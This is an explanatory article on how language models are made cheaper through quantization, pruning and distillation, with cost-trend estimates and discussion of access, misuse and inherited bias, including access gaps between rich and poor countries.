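# Cheaper and smaller language models: access, misuse and inherited bias

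## What makes a language model cheap, and what is claimed to follow

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do tools that write code, summarize documents or sort job applications. The largest models need dozens of specialized processors to answer a stream of requests, which few organizations can afford. To cut the cost, developers train models more efficiently, build smaller ones, and shrink finished models until they fit on a laptop or a phone.

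The argument is that a model that needs less computing power and memory can reach more people and may use less electricity, but that its lower cost also helps spammers and fraudsters. Another concern is that wider use will bring any prejudices the model learned from its training text into more decisions about people, such as who gets an interview or a loan.

Researchers who develop methods for shrinking language models often discuss both the benefits and the risks. In *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) expect lower energy use, more private use on people's own devices, and cheaper research, but also easier disinformation and spam, worse results for under-represented dialects and groups, and more surveillance by models that run inside cameras. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) wrote that their method made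 very large models more accessible "for better or for worse", and called for a thorough study of how such methods affect bias.

Policy researchers make a similar case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an explainer about the models of 2023 that small, freely available models would speed up research but also spread in ways regulators could hardly track. In *Making big leaps with small models*, Sandhu sees opportunities for non-profits and local businesses and a smaller environmental footprint, but also more misuse and job losses.

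Some descriptions of cheaper models cover the benefits but not misuse. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, a start-up's announcement of a model that fits on a phone, promises that running a long task on the user's own device has no marginal cost apart from electricity, and that the user's data never leaves the device. It does not mention misuse. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) presents lower cost and wider access as benefits. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in a checklist whether they have discussed possible harms. The paper's checklist entry answers no and calls the lack of discussion of misuse a "notable omission".

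The claims are several years old. *Movement Pruning* (2020) argued for smaller models on grounds of privacy, energy and access, and added that outsiders who can run a large model on one processor can also examine it for gender bias. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, discussed misuse, bias and energy as separate issues. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) noted that if only a few organizations control access, most people are left without it. Most of these claims are about what could happen, and they appear in papers that set out to measure something else.

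### Cheap, small and compressed

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. A model labeled "27B" has about 27 billion of them. Text goes in and out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that rent out models usually charge by the token. To write one token, the model runs the text so far through its parameters in a long series of multiplications to get a probability for every possible next token.

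Developers set a model's parameters in two stages. In the main training phase, they feed the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and gradually adjust the parameters to make the token that really came next more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* points out that this goal is only a proxy for what people want from a model. So developers add alignment training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and avoid stereotypes. Shrinking the finished model may disturb what it learned in either stage. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), for instance, reports that heavy shrinking can bring back stereotypes from the main phase.

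A cheap model has a low price per task, a small model has few parameters, and a compressed model has been reduced after training, whatever its original size. Writers on this subject often use the three terms interchangeably.

A language model can be cheap to use without being small. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, undercuts closed American rivals on price, yet it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of the best consumer graphics card. Users get the low price by renting the model from a provider with enough hardware to run it.

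A small model can also be expensive to run. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) concerns models that pass text through the same parameters several times, which adds computation and energy use but no parameters. Longer answers cost more too, so a small model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning may cost more to run than a larger one that answers in a hundred.

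There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports one definition that extends to about 30 billion parameters and another that covers 100 million to 5 billion, and sets its own limit for "tiny" models at 3 billion. Sandhu's examples of small models have 3 to 14 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues against any fixed number, because a model considered large today may later be considered small, and proposes defining small models by whether they run on ordinary consumer devices. That test suits questions about access and misuse, which depend on who can run the model. By this test, a small language model has few enough parameters to run on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Compression makes the boundary less clear, because it can let a model with many parameters run on the same devices.

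A cheap model may or may not be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses "open" in roughly this sense, and notes that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. A company that keeps a cheap model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but it can't do this once people run copies on their own computers.

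### How much memory a model needs

Which devices can run a model depends on how much memory it needs. That amount, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers usually store a finished model at 16 bits per parameter, known as the full-precision version. At that precision, Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8, or 54 billion bytes.

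Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured how many bits per parameter several shrunken versions of this model use, which can differ a good deal from the label. The sizes below come from those measurements and are shown next to the sizes PrismML states.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Bits per parameter (Ferrara) | Computed size | Size stated by PrismML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 16 | 54 GB | 54 GB |
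| Sold as "4-bit" | 5.235 | 17.7 GB | 18 GB for a good 4-bit build |
| One-bit Bonsai | 1.128 | 3.8 GB | 3.9 GB |

The small gap in the last row is partly because "27B" is a rounded-down figure. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the technical description of a sister model, reports about 27.3 billion language weights.

A device's memory must hold more than the model's parameters. As it generates text, a model stores intermediate results for every token it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache (for "keys and values"), grows with the length of the text. The model also needs room for activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. On a phone, the operating system also reserves much of the memory. According to PrismML, an iPhone with 12 GB lets a model use about 6 GB. The one-bit version fits with about 2 GB left for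 everything else, while the 18 GB version is far too large.

Frantar and colleagues faced the same limits at a larger scale. They compressed OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion parameters, to 3 bits per parameter. The compressed model took about 63 GB, plus roughly 9 GB for the KV cache at its maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so it fitted on one 80 GB processor. The full-precision version needed five, and a 4-bit version would still have been too large for one.

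A model that uses less memory also runs faster. To write each token, the processor has to fetch the parameters from memory, and for a single user the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *AWQ* for a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card. Their 4-bit versions of a range of models ran a little over three times as fast as a standard 16-bit implementation. Frantar and colleagues cut the time OPT-175B took per token from 589 milliseconds on eight mid-priced processors to 130 milliseconds on two. They stress that their method does not reduce the amount of arithmetic, so the gain comes from moving less data.

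### Quantization

Quantization keeps every parameter and stores each one with fewer bits. Three bits can represent only eight different values, so each weight has to move to the nearest one available. The rule has three steps: divide the weight by a scale, round to a whole number, and multiply by the scale again when the model runs. In symbols, with *w* for the weight and *s* for the scale,

$$\hat{w} = s \times \mathrm{round}(w / s)$$

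Only the whole numbers and the scale need storing. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full rule, which also clips any result outside the range the bits allow. A common scale, used in *SmoothQuant* (2022), is the largest value in the group divided by the largest whole number available. For *N* bits that number is 2^(N−1) − 1, so for 3 bits it is 3.

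For example, if the weights are 0.9, −0.31 and 0.04, the largest is 0.9, so the scale is 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3. Dividing by 0.3 gives 3, −1.03 and 0.13, which round to 3, −1 and 0. Multiplying back gives 0.9, −0.3 and 0, so the third weight is lost. A single outlier makes the rounding errors much larger. If the same group also held a weight of 3.0, the scale would be 1.0, and −0.31 would round to zero as well. Many methods therefore split the weights into small groups, often of 128, and give each group its own scale. The extra scales take up a fraction of a bit per weight.

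Plain rounding works well at 8 bits but badly below that. Better methods use calibration data, a small sample of text, to find which rounding errors matter. GPTQ runs 128 random excerpts from web pages through the model and rounds the weights column by column. After rounding each column, it adjusts the remaining columns to keep the layer's output on those excerpts close to the original. AWQ uses its sample to find which inputs to a layer have the largest values, then scales up the weights that multiply those inputs before rounding, so that they lose less precision.

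Frantar and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OPT-175B scored 8.34 at full precision. With plain rounding, it scored 10.54 at 4 bits and about 7,300 at 3 bits, where it no longer worked. With GPTQ, it scored 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

Lin and colleagues tested which weights matter most when a model is compressed. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, plain rounding to 3 bits raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at full precision lowered it only to 22.37 when they chose the channels with the largest weights, but to 11.39 when they chose those with the largest inputs on the calibration text. A weight's importance therefore depends on the text that passes through the model, and a method that protects important weights protects the ones that matter for its calibration sample. This makes the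 worry of Zhang and colleagues reasonable, though it doesn't prove that a group or dialect missing from the sample will suffer.

GPTQ and AWQ round a model's weights after training, so they take little compute to apply. Frantar and colleagues needed about four hours on one processor for their largest models. Developers can instead simulate the rounding during training, so that the model adjusts to it. Song and colleagues describe this as more accurate at very low precision, but it requires training the model again.

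### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters. The oldest method, magnitude pruning, ranks the weights by size, ignoring the sign, and sets the smallest to zero. Of the three weights above, 0.04 would be removed first. This method assumes that a weight close to zero contributes little to the result. The AWQ experiment suggests that the size of the input matters too, since a small weight can contribute more than a large one if its input is large enough.

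Newer methods for language models therefore use the inputs too. *Dynamics as Code* (2026) describes Wanda as combining the size of each weight with activation statistics from a small calibration set. SparseGPT treats pruning as a regression problem, finding a set of weights, many of them zero, that can replace the original. According to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), one reason for this care is that an error in one layer passes into the next, and errors can accumulate over a long answer.

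Removing individual weights sets them to zero but leaves the matrix the same size. An ordinary processor still multiplies by the zeros, so a model can lose half its weights and run no faster. The file also stays the same size unless the software stores the matrix in a special format. Structured pruning avoids both problems by removing whole neurons, channels or layers. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) notes that standard hardware handles the resulting smaller models more easily. However, structured pruning is less precise because it removes useful weights along with useless ones, so developers often train the model a little more afterwards to restore its performance.

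Simple tests, such as multiple-choice knowledge questions, can miss some of that damage. *UniComp* (2026) compared the three families of compression methods on the same models. After pruning with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, kept about 84% of its score on knowledge questions but only 40% of its score on reasoning. Quantized versions kept more than 97% of the knowledge score but did somewhat worse on harder reasoning and on languages other than English.

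### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model, which stays unchanged.

Models normally learn from the right answers alone. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed training the student on the teacher's probabilities instead, because the probabilities of wrong answers are also informative. In their example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that is still much more likely than it being mistaken for a carrot. The student can't learn this from the label "BMW" alone.

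Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "The surgeon washed", and gives "his" a probability of 98%, "her" 1.9% and "their" 0.1%. The last two are so small that they would hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*. If *z* is the raw score that a model gives each token *i*, its softened probability is

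$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 this is the model's normal output. At *T* = 4 the three figures become roughly 64%, 24% and 12%, and the student can learn from all of them. Training then pushes down a loss, a number that measures how far the student's softened probabilities *q* lie from the teacher's *p*:

$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The factor *T*² compensates for softening, which shrinks the training signal. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) used this loss with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a factor of 16, which corresponds to a temperature of 4. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss slightly differently, with the same effect on training, and got their best results by adding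 a second term, with less weight, that trains the student on the correct answer. Among later variants, MiniLLM swaps *p* and *q* in the sum, which penalizes the student mainly for producing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, and less for failing to cover everything the teacher might produce.

In the surgeon example, a student that matches the teacher perfectly has also learned the teacher's assumption about surgeons, because the loss penalizes any difference from the teacher's predictions, whether those predictions reflect grammar or prejudice.

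An early experiment shows how much a small network can learn from a larger one's output probabilities. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller "student" network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the large one. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once the researchers had corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. Recognizing digits is very different from processing language, but the result suggests that leaving a trait out of the examples may not keep it out of the student.

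Distillation in this strict sense requires the teacher's probabilities. In a looser version, developers train the small model on just the text of a large model's answers. CSET pointed out that developers may be able to do this with expensive proprietary models, even without access to their parameters. Both versions require training the student, so distillation usually costs far more than quantizing an existing model.

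### Three kinds of harm

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm, for example to write scam messages or disinformation. The NeurIPS checklist distinguishes misuse from harms that arise when people use a technology as intended, whether it works correctly or gives wrong results. Bias falls into the second group, since the user may mean well and never notice it.

Bias can cause representational harm or allocation harm. Representational harm is stereotyping or demeaning a group, as when a chatbot describes the people of some religion as greedy. Allocation harm is unequal treatment in decisions about jobs, loans, liberty or services. Either can occur without the other. A screening tool that never produces offensive text might still rank equally qualified applicants differently because of their names, and a story-writing assistant can produce many stereotypes without being used to make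 decisions about people. *EvoPrompting* (2023) lists both among the known harms of language models, right after suggesting that smaller models could widen access and save energy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* counts law enforcement and decisions about credit, employment and housing among the high-stakes uses.

The misuse risk from a cheaper model depends on what it adds to what people could already do, which risk analysts call marginal risk. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which presents a compression method, says that lower cost may slightly amplify misuse that was already feasible with the uncompressed model. That is plausible for someone who could afford the original, but less so for someone whose hardware could not have run it. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) emphasizes the second case, in which local models lower the barrier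 to harmful automation. It also warns that people may mistake neatly formatted output for competence.

The charge of bias contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that a cheap model spreads whatever bias it has, because more organizations use it for more decisions. This could be true even if compression did not change the model's answers. The other is that compression itself makes the bias worse, and the experimental results on this are mixed. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) cites experiments that found more errors for under-represented groups at every level of compression, and others in which moderately quantized models were fairer than before quantization.

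## How falling costs spread capability to more people

The arguments about access, misuse and bias all assume that capable models get cheap enough for people who couldn't afford them before. Costs can fall quickly. In 2017, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of who gains from such a fall and when.

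### The access effect and the performance effect

Their model starts from the money *i* that a developer spends on training. The money buys computing power, or compute, counted in arithmetic operations. How many operations a sum buys depends on the price of hardware, a relationship they write as *f*ₕ. Training then turns the operations into performance *p*, a measurable quantity such as how well a model predicts text. How much performance the operations yield depends on the quality of the algorithms, *f*ₐ. Putting the two together gives

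$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for the ImageNet result about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over the four years from 2017 to 2021, those rates imply a fourfold gain from hardware and a fortyfold gain from algorithms. Combined, they imply a 160-fold fall in cost, which is close to the actual 200-fold fall. Language models got cheaper at a similar rate. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

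As computing gets cheaper and algorithms more efficient, a developer who spends the same amount next year as this year gets a better model. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. A developer who only wants this year's performance can spend less, which is the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, the same shift of the curve can be read as a move upward (the performance effect) or to the left (the access effect).

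Pilz and colleagues show what this means for different people by following one ability, "Capability X", which a model has once its performance passes some threshold. They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, each spending a fixed amount. At first none of them can reach X. The large investor reaches it after one round of improvements, the company after a second and the individual after a third. By then the investor and the company have models far better than X requires.

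The length of the wait depends on the gap between budgets. If the cost of a given performance falls by a factor *r* each year, a developer with a budget *k* times smaller arrives later by

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\log k}{\log r}$$

At the ImageNet rates, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 3.6-fold a year, so a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would match the leader's performance roughly three and a half years later.

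### Why the largest spenders stay ahead

In this model, the individual who reaches X never catches up with the large investor, because each improvement helps both. In reality, the leaders also raise their budgets. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending covers more than training, but few others could match it. Leading developers also tend to find better algorithms first and increasingly keep them secret, and some design their own chips.

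A ceiling on useful performance would let those behind the leaders catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth paying for. Pilz and colleagues also give the example of a voice control system with a fixed list of commands, which gains nothing from knowing rarer words. If writing a passable scam email or sorting job applications is a task of this sort, the important date is when people can afford an adequate model, however far ahead the leaders are. But in direct contests such as trading or litigation, even a slight edge may be worth a great deal. Leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building a model into software that people already use.

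Releasing weights changes the result much more. The basic model assumes that developers can use only what they have trained themselves. Once a large developer publishes a model's parameters, others can use the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't take the release back. Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day, it found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's top open-weight model, on an index that combines many tests. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't release all their best systems. On cybersecurity tasks the lag is six to seven months,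 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A few months is a much shorter wait than three and a half years, but few people have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. For most people, the cost of running a model therefore matters most.

### From training costs to running costs

The two effects also apply if *i* is the money spent on a task and *b* is the compute that goes into the answer. Better chips, smaller models and quantization make a given answer cheaper and let a fixed budget buy a better one.

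Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, but many more people can use one, because the companies pay for the training once and rent the result to millions of customers. A student can put a question to the same model as a bank, but can't afford to ask a million questions, because running the model costs money each time. Epoch AI, in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees that this cost recurs but argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so quickly.

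The price a customer pays also includes the provider's profit. It can fall because of competition, without any technical progress.

### How fast prices fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of a whole test rather than the price of a token. They first released the work in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, or standard test, by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived web pages and run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

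$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

where *t* is time in years and the logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. Their main estimates cover only models on the price frontier, those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

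| Benchmark | Yearly fall, price-frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the fall in cost as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today costs $10 to $20 after one year and $1 to $4 after two. The science interval alone allows a cost of about $9 to $41 after the first year. The software estimate is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

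The average also combines very different rates for easy and hard tasks. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. At the slower rate, the $100 task would still cost about $35 after two years. People who need only basic abilities therefore save less as prices continue to fall, although those abilities were cheaper to begin with.

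To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which leave little room for profit because any company can host them. Their prices fell a little under fivefold a year on both the science and mathematics tests. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation. On the mathematics test, overall prices fell more than twice as fast as open-weight prices, which suggests that competition caused much of the overall fall on that test.

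Other estimates vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI earlier looked at the price per token and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, but warned that the fastest declines might not last. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because newer models use more tokens, which the price per token leaves out. In September 2026, an Epoch AI article by Roodman and Bye estimated that AI's price had fallen 13-fold over the year.

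At the low end of estimates, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is less than a twofold drop per year. These rates probably understate how fast a given ability gets cheaper, because they track classes of models rather than a fixed score, and the models in each class also improve.

According to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported by Fortune (2026), American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a drop of 41%. Some of the drop came from customers switching away from frontier models, which fell from about 53% of usage to 45% between early August and September.

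### Less training, smaller models, ordinary hardware

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. No single test covers enough years to show this, because early models score near zero on hard tests and later ones score near 100% on easy ones. They therefore combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. They then compared each frontier model's rating with its training compute to see how much of the improvement more compute could explain.

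This method reduces everything a model can do to one number, and the weaknesses of the tests carry over to that number. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the fall in the cost of developing models at only threefold a year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be about two and a half years behind at the sixfold rate and more than four years behind at the threefold rate.

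Models of a given ability are also shrinking. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, using results from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each date, Puri took the models above a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For models averaging above 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. The same pattern appeared on each test separately.

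A model one-tenth the size can run on a laptop instead of a server. At full precision, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB of memory and a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model needs about 3.5 GB, which fits on a recent phone. Puri is mainly concerned with how this affects misuse, and simulates several harmful campaigns on such hardware.

The trend has some weak points. A score of 35% is modest even for that leaderboard, where the best model scored 52%. The size Puri tracks also depends on which models people upload, so many small models scoring just above 35% would lower it without any new technique. The paper dates from January 2026, but the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the tenfold drop probably describes 2024 better than 2025.

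In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card to match frontier performance. It first worked out the largest model that would fit on a card. An RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has 32 GB of memory, enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits plus the KV cache and other software. For the previous generation of cards, it set the limit at 28 billion parameters. It then fitted one trend line to the best models within these limits and another to the best models overall, and measured the average gap in time between the two lines.

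| Measure | Average lag |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

A person with a good gaming computer could run a model close to the best of six to twelve months earlier. But the calculation allows for only about 8,000 tokens of text, and models that write out their reasoning can produce 20,000 in one answer. By Epoch AI's figures, the KV cache would then grow from under 7 GB to about 15 GB, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters, and the strongest models in the comparison would no longer fit.

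### Test scores and total spending

Epoch AI and Puri both warn that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks. A model tuned this way can match last year's frontier on a science test and still do worse at the work people want from it. The table above is consistent with this, since the lag is longest on LM Arena, which relies on people's preferences rather than fixed questions. LM Arena has its own flaws, and small models were also improving faster than the frontier on it, gaining 125 rating points a year compared with 80.

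Longer outputs also offset some of the savings. Epoch AI found that the average output length of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, was growing fivefold a year. If the price per token falls tenfold while the number of tokens rises fivefold, the price of the task only halves.

For the most capable models, larger size and extra tokens have more than offset the savings. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model available on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, although only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the science test constant, scores improved at only about half the usual pace. A fixed budget buys more capability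 each year, consistent with the performance effect, but some of the widely reported progress came from spending more on each answer.

Total spending has risen as well. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Spending therefore rose about 2.4-fold a year and output about 21-fold, so the cost per unit of output fell roughly ninefold a year. This is close to the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues but doesn't independently confirm it, because Korinek and McKelvey also use falling prices at fixed performance to adjust for quality.

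Customers don't always respond to lower prices by spending more. In August 2026 the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. Many consumers can use the best models today, but Gundlach and colleagues worry that if the cost of running them keeps rising, access may narrow to people and organizations with large budgets, even as last year's abilities become almost free.

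## Who gains access, and what low cost does not fix

People who can't afford the newest models stand to gain the most if last year's abilities become almost free. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* makes this case under the name "small AI". Many tasks in poorer countries, such as sorting a benefits claim or flagging a fraudulent payment, need only a fraction of a frontier model's computing power. Small models have also become far more capable. The smallest model about as good as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. At 4 bits per parameter, the 2024 model takes up about 1.9 GB, which fits on many phones.

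### The case for wider access

A model on a person's own device works without an internet connection, and the person's questions never leave the device. An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware pays no fee per question and can keep medical or tax records inside the country. But the World Bank points out that setting up a model takes money and skill, so an organization that uses AI only lightly pays less for a commercial service.

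Local developers can also train an open-weight model further on text in their own language. In the Brookings Institution article *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?*, Tanner and Kerry (2025) argue that small models suit languages with little digital text because they can learn from much smaller datasets. The company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM, a model with 400 million parameters, on 1.9 billion tokens in languages such as isiZulu, Yoruba and Swahili.

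Some specialized models beat larger ones. AfriBERTa was trained on less than a gigabyte of text in 11 African languages, and small models adapted from it have outperformed XLM-R, a larger model that covers over 100 languages, on tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. All these models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are narrow, so the result is better evidence for specialized tools than for general assistants. Brookings, whose article discusses language projects by Meta and IBM, discloses that both companies are among its donors, as are Microsoft and Google.

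*Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) is more about who controls the models. Companies that rent out AI often withdraw versions that customers rely on, and they generally hide a model's reasoning and how it uses feedback. People who run an open-weight model themselves can keep the version they have and study how it works, which also helps researchers test models for bias.

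Raffel would go further and give each person a model of their own. A "Colin model" would write in Raffel's voice and know Raffel's tastes, and anyone who wanted its help would have to work with Raffel. Raffel hopes such models would make workers more valuable instead of replacing them. That would require a way to prevent theft of the models, and employers who prefer a personal model to a cheaper general one that does similar work. Raffel concedes that local models alone would give a company no clear reason to keep a worker whose job it could cheaply automate.

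Downloading a model also gives users only partial independence from the big suppliers, because someone still has to pay to train it. The best open-weight models come mostly from rich companies, disproportionately Chinese ones. Raffel worries that these companies will become less generous as costs rise, and wants more public investment. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

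### Who uses AI now

Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people who have used a generative AI product. It adjusts usage data from its own products for differences in devices, internet access and population. The 2026 figures in the table cover people aged 15 to 64. They come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the second quarter.

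| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The absolute gap in AI use between North and South widened while prices fell, although use grew by about a quarter in both groups. Data from Microsoft's products may miss people who use an offline model or a text-message service, which are the kinds of access that small AI is supposed to provide.

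The World Bank finds much larger differences when it groups countries by income. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so the last figure amounts to roughly two in every thousand people there. ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch, so the price of the model can't explain most of this difference.

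Internet users in middle-income countries visited tools such as ChatGPT less than 0.4 times a month on average, compared with almost three times in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). Middle-income countries still produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), but they have very large populations.

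For simple uses, the gap is smaller among businesses. In World Bank surveys, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The surveys cover formal firms, however, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. The gap is wider for more advanced uses.

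### Trials in health, farming and education

Use is easier to measure than benefit. The World Bank describes five small AI services, two of which researchers have tested in randomized trials.

| Service | What it does | Reported result | What it runs on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTS (Kenya) | Answers new and expectant mothers' questions by text | Randomized trial in 40 health facilities: mothers knew more and sought care more often | Small language model on its own server |
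| Rori (Ghana) | Teaches mathematics by text | Randomized trial: about one extra year of learning | Large model in the cloud |
| Nuru | Diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf | More accurate than agricultural advisers | Small model on a phone, offline |
| Cough Against TB (India) | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | Flagged 9 in 10 people who had the disease | Small model on a phone, offline |
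| Ask Viamo Anything (Botswana, Pakistan, Zambia) | Answers spoken questions in a phone call | Returning users had longer conversations on more topics | Large model in the cloud |

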